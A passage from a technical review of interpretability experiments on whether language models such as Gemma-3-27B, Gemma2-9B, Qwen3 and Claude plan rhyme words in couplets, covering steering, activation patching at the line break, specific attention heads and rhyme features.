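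These controls test the ending better than the words before it. A random vector is very unlikely to produce a chosen rhyme, but it could easily change the middle of a line. Hanna and Ameisen ran a random-feature control on their article and verb tasks, but not on their couplets. For couplets, they compared steered lines with randomly sampled ones, which shows how much lines vary without intervention. It would also be useful to add a random vector of the same size at the end of the first line and measure how early the second line changes.

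Interventions that damage the text can also raise the regeneration rate. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features that mark the approaching end of a line, the models sometimes rhymed over and over, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Removing the last word from such a line leaves words that may well prompt another rhyme, so the test would score the line as well prepared. A regeneration test should therefore check that the lines make sense and leave out any that already contain another word with the new rhyme. Nainani and colleagues exclude similar cases from their counts.

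### A different reading of the first line

The remaining explanation is that the intervention works, the text is coherent and the rhyme shapes the words before it, but the model had not chosen and stored a target word. For example, after steering at "wing" towards *-ight*, the model may continue as if the first line had ended in "flight", and its second line will suit the new rhyme as well as its lines usually do.

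A good regeneration rate cannot exclude this. When the model writes "golden", the influence of the rhyme could come from any of three sources:

- the last word of the first line, which the model can use through attention at every step
- a copy of the rhyme sound at the line break
- a particular word, such as "light", that the model has already chosen

Only the third is a stored target word. Steering at the last word of the first line changes all three, since the other two depend on that word. Steering at the line break is more informative because it leaves that word unchanged. If the second line still ends with the new rhyme, the model must be using something at the line break.

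### The line break in three model families

Ma and Rui's study is the broadest test of whether models use the line break. It covers 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first tested how far ahead probes can predict ordinary text. They had models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and trained probes to predict tokens at various distances. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from token frequency. In the couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it much better than probes predicted ordinary text at that distance.

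Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because a rhyme word's sound is fixed in advance, unlike an ordinary word's. A comparison within the couplets is more informative: probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break did better than probes at the tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme word. The rhyme information therefore seems to be concentrated at the end of the first line, rather than simply becoming clearer as the model approaches the rhyme.

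In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the rhyme better at the line break than at the next token. Ma and Rui point out that this could happen without planning. If attention at the line break draws heavily on the word just before it, the line break will contain information about that word's sound, whether or not anything later uses it.

They therefore patched the activations. The table shows how often the model wrote the new rhyme when they replaced every layer at one position, based on 100 completions for each figure:

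| | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B** | 76% | 1% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 85% | 67% |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 75% | 2% |

In the 11 smaller models, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information at the line break, while all the others continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

Patching one layer at a time shows how Gemma-3-27B differs. In its lower layers, patching the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word drops sharply and the effect at the line break rises. The line-break effect peaks at layer 33, where patching produces the new rhyme in 63% of completions. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, and the rate for single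 pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Patching the comma between the last word and the line break has almost no effect at any layer, so the information seems to move directly from the last word to the line break.

This move does not occur in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where replacing the last word works at every layer but replacing the line break doesn't work at any.

### Five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B

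Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention weight from the line break to the last word of the first line. For three heads, this weight was at least 95%.

Replacing the outputs of the top three heads together still did almost nothing. With the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, the new rhyme appeared in 46% of completions. This test does not show where the heads got their information, so Ma and Rui added a stricter one:

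1. Run the original prompt, but replace the activation at the last word with the one from the other prompt. Save what the five heads then write at the line break.
2. Run the original prompt again without that replacement, and insert only the saved outputs of the five heads.

In the second run, the last word is the original one, and the only information about the other rhyme is what the five heads would have copied from it. The model wrote the new rhyme in 57% of completions, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. Adding more heads did not raise the rate, which fell to 32% with 15 heads.

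This is good evidence that Gemma-3-27B puts information about the rhyme at the line break and can use it there. It does not show that the information is a target word. The heads copy information from the last word of the first line, so it may amount to "the first line ends in *-ear*" rather than "end this line with *appear*". Ma and Rui also patched the MLPs at the line break, and this never produced the new rhyme. If the model chose a word there, the MLPs would probably contribute, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for the rhyme sound activate features for "rabbit" and "habit". The result is weak evidence against a chosen word, though a word could emerge from many components that have no effect when patched one group at a time.

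Patching is also limited because it shows what the model does with rhyme information that a researcher has inserted. Ma and Rui accept that the model might not use the line break in the same way when nobody intervenes. Blocking attention is a better test. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break in the same model, it still rhymed well, because the last word of the first line was still available. The line break is therefore only one source of the rhyme in this model.

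### Two attention heads in Gemma2-9B

Maar and colleagues traced the next stage, from the end of the first line to the words of the second. They steered Gemma2-9B in layer 27 at the line break and looked at positions near the middle of the second line where the steering strongly changed the predictions. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, mattered most.

To measure their influence, the researchers turned the steering off and gave only these two heads the outputs they have under steering. They compared the scores of the old and new continuations in each condition, where d is the score of the new one minus that of the old one:

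share recovered = (d with the two heads replaced − d without steering) / (d with steering − d without steering)

| Start of second line | Old and new continuations | Share recovered | Odds with only the two heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| And stood for years, enduring | "every trick" / "sun and rain" | 89% | 100 to 1 for the new |
| Now he's laid upon the floor, | "in vain" / "quite sick" | 59% | 4 to 1 for the new |
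| Soaring above | "where true joy will sing" / "bathed in golden light" | 93% | 8 to 1 for the new |
| Echoing whispers of legends, though the | "day and the night" / "the ages they sing" | 66% | 3 to 1 for the old |

In three of the four couplets, two heads out of several hundred were enough to make a different continuation more likely than the original. In the fourth, they moved the odds most of the way, but the original continuation remained more likely. The heads may matter less at positions where steering has less effect.

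At every token of the second line, the two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break, so the model has the rhyme available throughout the line. But the heads noticeably affect the prediction only at some positions, usually towards the end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the heads' output into particular words. When the model writes "bathed" after "Soaring above", the rhyme affects that choice directly, without changing the earlier words.

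A sparse autoencoder gives some idea of what the heads might be copying. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma2-9B responds to words that rhyme with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with this rhyme, it was also regularly active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, where no further rhyme is due. The feature therefore seems to encode the rhyme that the next line needs, but it represents the whole rhyme family and does not distinguish "light" from "night" or "fight". A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyme words but not to the line break, which fits the finding that steering at the line break does not work in that model.

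Qwen3 seems to retrieve the rhyme even later. Hanna and Ameisen took couplets that the models had originally rhymed and, at the last word of the first line, suppressed the features that mark the end of a line. In all but the smallest model, fewer than 20% of the couplets still rhymed, although the text stayed fluent. Suppressing the features that mark the approaching end of the second line had a similar effect. In both cases, the models apparently failed to attend back to the rhyme. Redirecting just five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming well below its original level, though less than suppressing the features did. A model that works this way does not need a stored target, because it can write most of the line without one and retrieve the sound when it needs to rhyme.

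### Exchanging two words with the same rhyme

A change in how the model reads the first line's ending can explain a switch from one rhyme to another, but it cannot so easily explain a switch from "rabbit" to "habit". Both words rhyme with "grab it", so something more specific than the rhyme must have changed.

By this standard, the best evidence comes from changing "rabbit" to "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku and replacing "fight" with "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led Sonnet to write "morning". The injections of "green" are also hard to explain as a different reading of the first line. A model that behaved as if that line had ended in *-een* would have used "seen" and "queen" as well, but 70% of the lines ended in the injected word.

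By contrast, the evidence from open models includes thousands of lines and careful comparisons with chance, but nearly all of it concerns switches from one rhyme family to another. The exception is a small experiment in which Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets for each word, and the researchers kept only the handful of first lines after which the open model chose the intended word at least 80% of the time. They computed the steering vector from these lines at the line break and tested it on "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", with 500 samples per condition.

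Even the modest shift the researchers found might not have come from a stored word. A first line that strongly suggests "night" is probably about darkness, so the vector may have changed the scene instead of the target word. They measured how often each word appeared, but not whether the words before it changed to suit it.

A better version would exchange activations between runs that share a first line but happen to end in different words, and repeat this with first lines on many topics. Because the first line is the same, the exchange would not carry over a difference in topic or rhyme from the prompt. The exchange would have to wait until the second line has begun, because activations at the line break depend only on the text so far and are identical in both runs, even if random sampling later leads to different words. To intervene at the line break, the researcher would have to isolate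 the representation of each word within a single activation, as Anthropic's researchers did with "fight" and "light".

### Guidance without a stored word

The experiments on open models show that information about the rhyme guides the text before it, at least in some models and at some positions. This does not establish that the model chose "light" at the end of the first line, stored it and then used it to select "bathed" and "golden". A model could produce the same line by using the sound of the first line's last word afresh at each step.

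One reply is that this is still planning. A poet who has decided to rhyme with "night" but hasn't chosen a word already has a plan of sorts, and will avoid openings that leave no good way to end on that sound. The definition Maar and colleagues use allows for this. Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition, but even they treat the features for a rhyme sound as the most likely planning features in a couplet.

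Many things guide a whole line without being plans. A prompt in French leads to French words, and a sad first line leads to sad ones. These influences act on each word directly, whereas a requirement to rhyme applies only to the last word. If that requirement changes "where" to "bathed" several words earlier, and the change makes the rhyme easier to reach, it has the effect a plan should have. It seems reasonable to call this a plan for a rhyme, and to call a word planned only where there is evidence that the model had already chosen it.

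The two may also be stages of the same process. A sound alone cannot explain "golden", which prepares specifically for "light". Unless the phrase is an accident, the model normally has some preference for "light" by the time it writes "golden". It could form that preference at the line break, or only after writing "bathed". To find out, a researcher could replace "light" with "night" at each token in turn and let the model continue. If a replacement at the line break led to something like "beneath a starry night", the model would have been using a particular word from the start. If the replacement worked only from "bathed" onwards, the model would have started with a sound and chosen the word later.
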